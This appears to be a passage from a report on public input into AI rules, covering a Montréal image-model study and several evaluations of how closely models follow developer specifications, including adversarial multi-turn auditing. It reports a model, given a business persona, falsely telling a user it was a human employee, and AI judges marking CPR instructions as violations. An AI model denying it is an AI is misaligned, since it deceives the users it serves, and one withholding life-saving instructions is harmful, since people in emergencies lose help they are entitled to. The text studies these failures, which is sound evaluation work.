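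These examples are hypothetical, although Suresh and colleagues based them on existing uses and discussions with experts. A project in Montréal comes closer to a real test. *The urban right to AI* (Mushkani, 2026) describes two years of work with 30 community organisations on a model that generates images of public spaces. The project reduced 634 concepts from the community to six criteria and collected 37,710 comparisons between pairs of images. Mushkani used these to adapt Stable Diffusion XL, a general-purpose image model.

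Residents then made 2,100 judgements comparing the adapted model with the original.

| Judgement | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the adapted model | 700 | 33% |
| Preferred the original | 300 | 14% |
| Neutral | 1,100 | 52% |

The adapted model won 70 per cent of the judgements that expressed a preference, but most expressed none. Mushkani argues that planners should treat the neutral answers as a reason for more discussion instead of training the model to force a choice. The comparison with an unmodified model is valuable because it shows that people's input changed the images in a direction they tended to prefer. But it took place in a workshop, so it is evidence for the fourth link, not for a change in real planning.

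A domain layer also has limits. An adapted model inherits faults from the base model, as Suresh and colleagues acknowledge, and its owners may have to start again if the company changes or withdraws the base model. The work between projects also needs funding. Many people will bypass the layer. Someone who asks ChatGPT about chest pain at home gets no benefit from rules that patient organisations wrote for a hospital's chatbot, unless OpenAI chooses to adopt them.

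Some rules also have to apply everywhere. A clinic, a school and a newspaper can reasonably want different tones, but none of them should be able to let a model help someone build a biological weapon, because the victims could be anywhere. Suresh and colleagues would keep participation in the base model, but argue that it is not enough on its own. A sensible division would be to consult the broad public on rules whose effects spread widely, and leave decisions about particular uses to the people who know those uses.

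### How closely models follow their written rules

If the public persuades a developer to change a model specification, the effect depends on how closely models follow the text. In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models with 2,360 prompts based on documents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. In the main comparison, a model from each developer answered the prompts and then judged whether its own answers followed that developer's rules. Anthropic's model judged that they did 82 per cent of the time, OpenAI's 76 per cent and Google's 64 per cent.

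Google's score is the least informative, because the test used rules published in 2022 for Sparrow, an earlier chatbot. The scores also don't show how often models break the rules in everyday use, because Ahmed and colleagues chose prompts to produce a mix of good and bad answers.

OpenAI's own test gives somewhat higher figures for newer models. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) reports that GPT-4o complied with the Model Spec on 72 per cent of 596 prompts, GPT-5 Thinking on 89 per cent and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87 per cent. Most of the prompts were simple, everyday requests. Guo and Wolfe advise against taking the absolute scores too seriously, because they don't reflect how important each rule is or how often it comes up. GPT-5 Thinking also graded the answers, so its top score may partly reflect a bias towards answers like its own.

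Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda tested models under more pressure in *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* (2026). They divided Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. An AI auditor then tried to get a model to break a particular rule in conversations of up to 30 turns. The table shows the share of conversations with a confirmed violation.

| Model | Anthropic's constitution | OpenAI's Model Spec |
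|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 (older) | 15.0% | No result reported |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 (newer) | 2.0% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o (older) | No result reported | 11.7% |
| GPT-5.2 (newer) | 15.0% | 3.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 12.4% | 6.1% |

The newer Claude and GPT models each broke their own developer's rules less often than competing models did. GPT-5.2 rarely broke OpenAI's rules but broke Anthropic's as often as the older Claude did. This is good evidence that developers can train models to follow a particular long document, which makes public input into such documents more worthwhile than it would have been a few years ago.

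The fall in the violation rate from 15 to 2 per cent doesn't show that training on the constitution caused the whole improvement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a rate of 7.3 per cent, and Jakkli and colleagues understood that it had not had the special training on the constitution that later models received. If so, more than half of the fall came before that training. The true rates may also be higher, because a different search method found violations that the auditor had missed.

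These tests cover models released up to early 2026. Anthropic has since reported that Claude Opus 5 scores "particularly high" on adherence to its constitution. GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, concludes in *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* that the public evidence still has significant gaps.

Many of the violations that remained in newer models came from conflicting rules. Anthropic's constitution says that Claude should never deny being an AI to someone who sincerely wants to know, but also that it should generally follow the instructions of the business using it. When a business's instructions gave Claude Opus 4.6 the role of a customer-service employee called Megan Rivera, the model told a user that it was a real member of the team. Adding a popular principle to the constitution could create more conflicts like this unless the developer also says which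 rule comes first. To help decide that, developers could show members of the public such cases and ask what the model should do.

Poor wording can also defeat a rule's purpose. One rule in the Model Spec required models to help prevent imminent harm, but to offer only disclaimers and general advice. Ahmed and colleagues found that AI judges marked answers as violations for explaining how to perform CPR. Training a model on those judgements could teach it to withhold instructions that could save someone's life.

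A rule proposed by participants can have a large or small effect depending on how the developer uses it. Anthropic found that improving the example answers in Claude's training consistently made the model behave better. Participants don't normally see these examples, so they can't tell whether the developer has understood what they meant.

Even a successful edit may be hard to detect. If a model already did what the public wants in 85 per cent of relevant conversations, and its replacement did so in 90 per cent after the developer added a rule, the rule could account for at most 5 percentage points. A researcher would need roughly 700 test conversations about that rule for each model to have a good chance of detecting a difference that small. OpenAI's published test has fewer than three prompts for each of the 225 clauses it covers.
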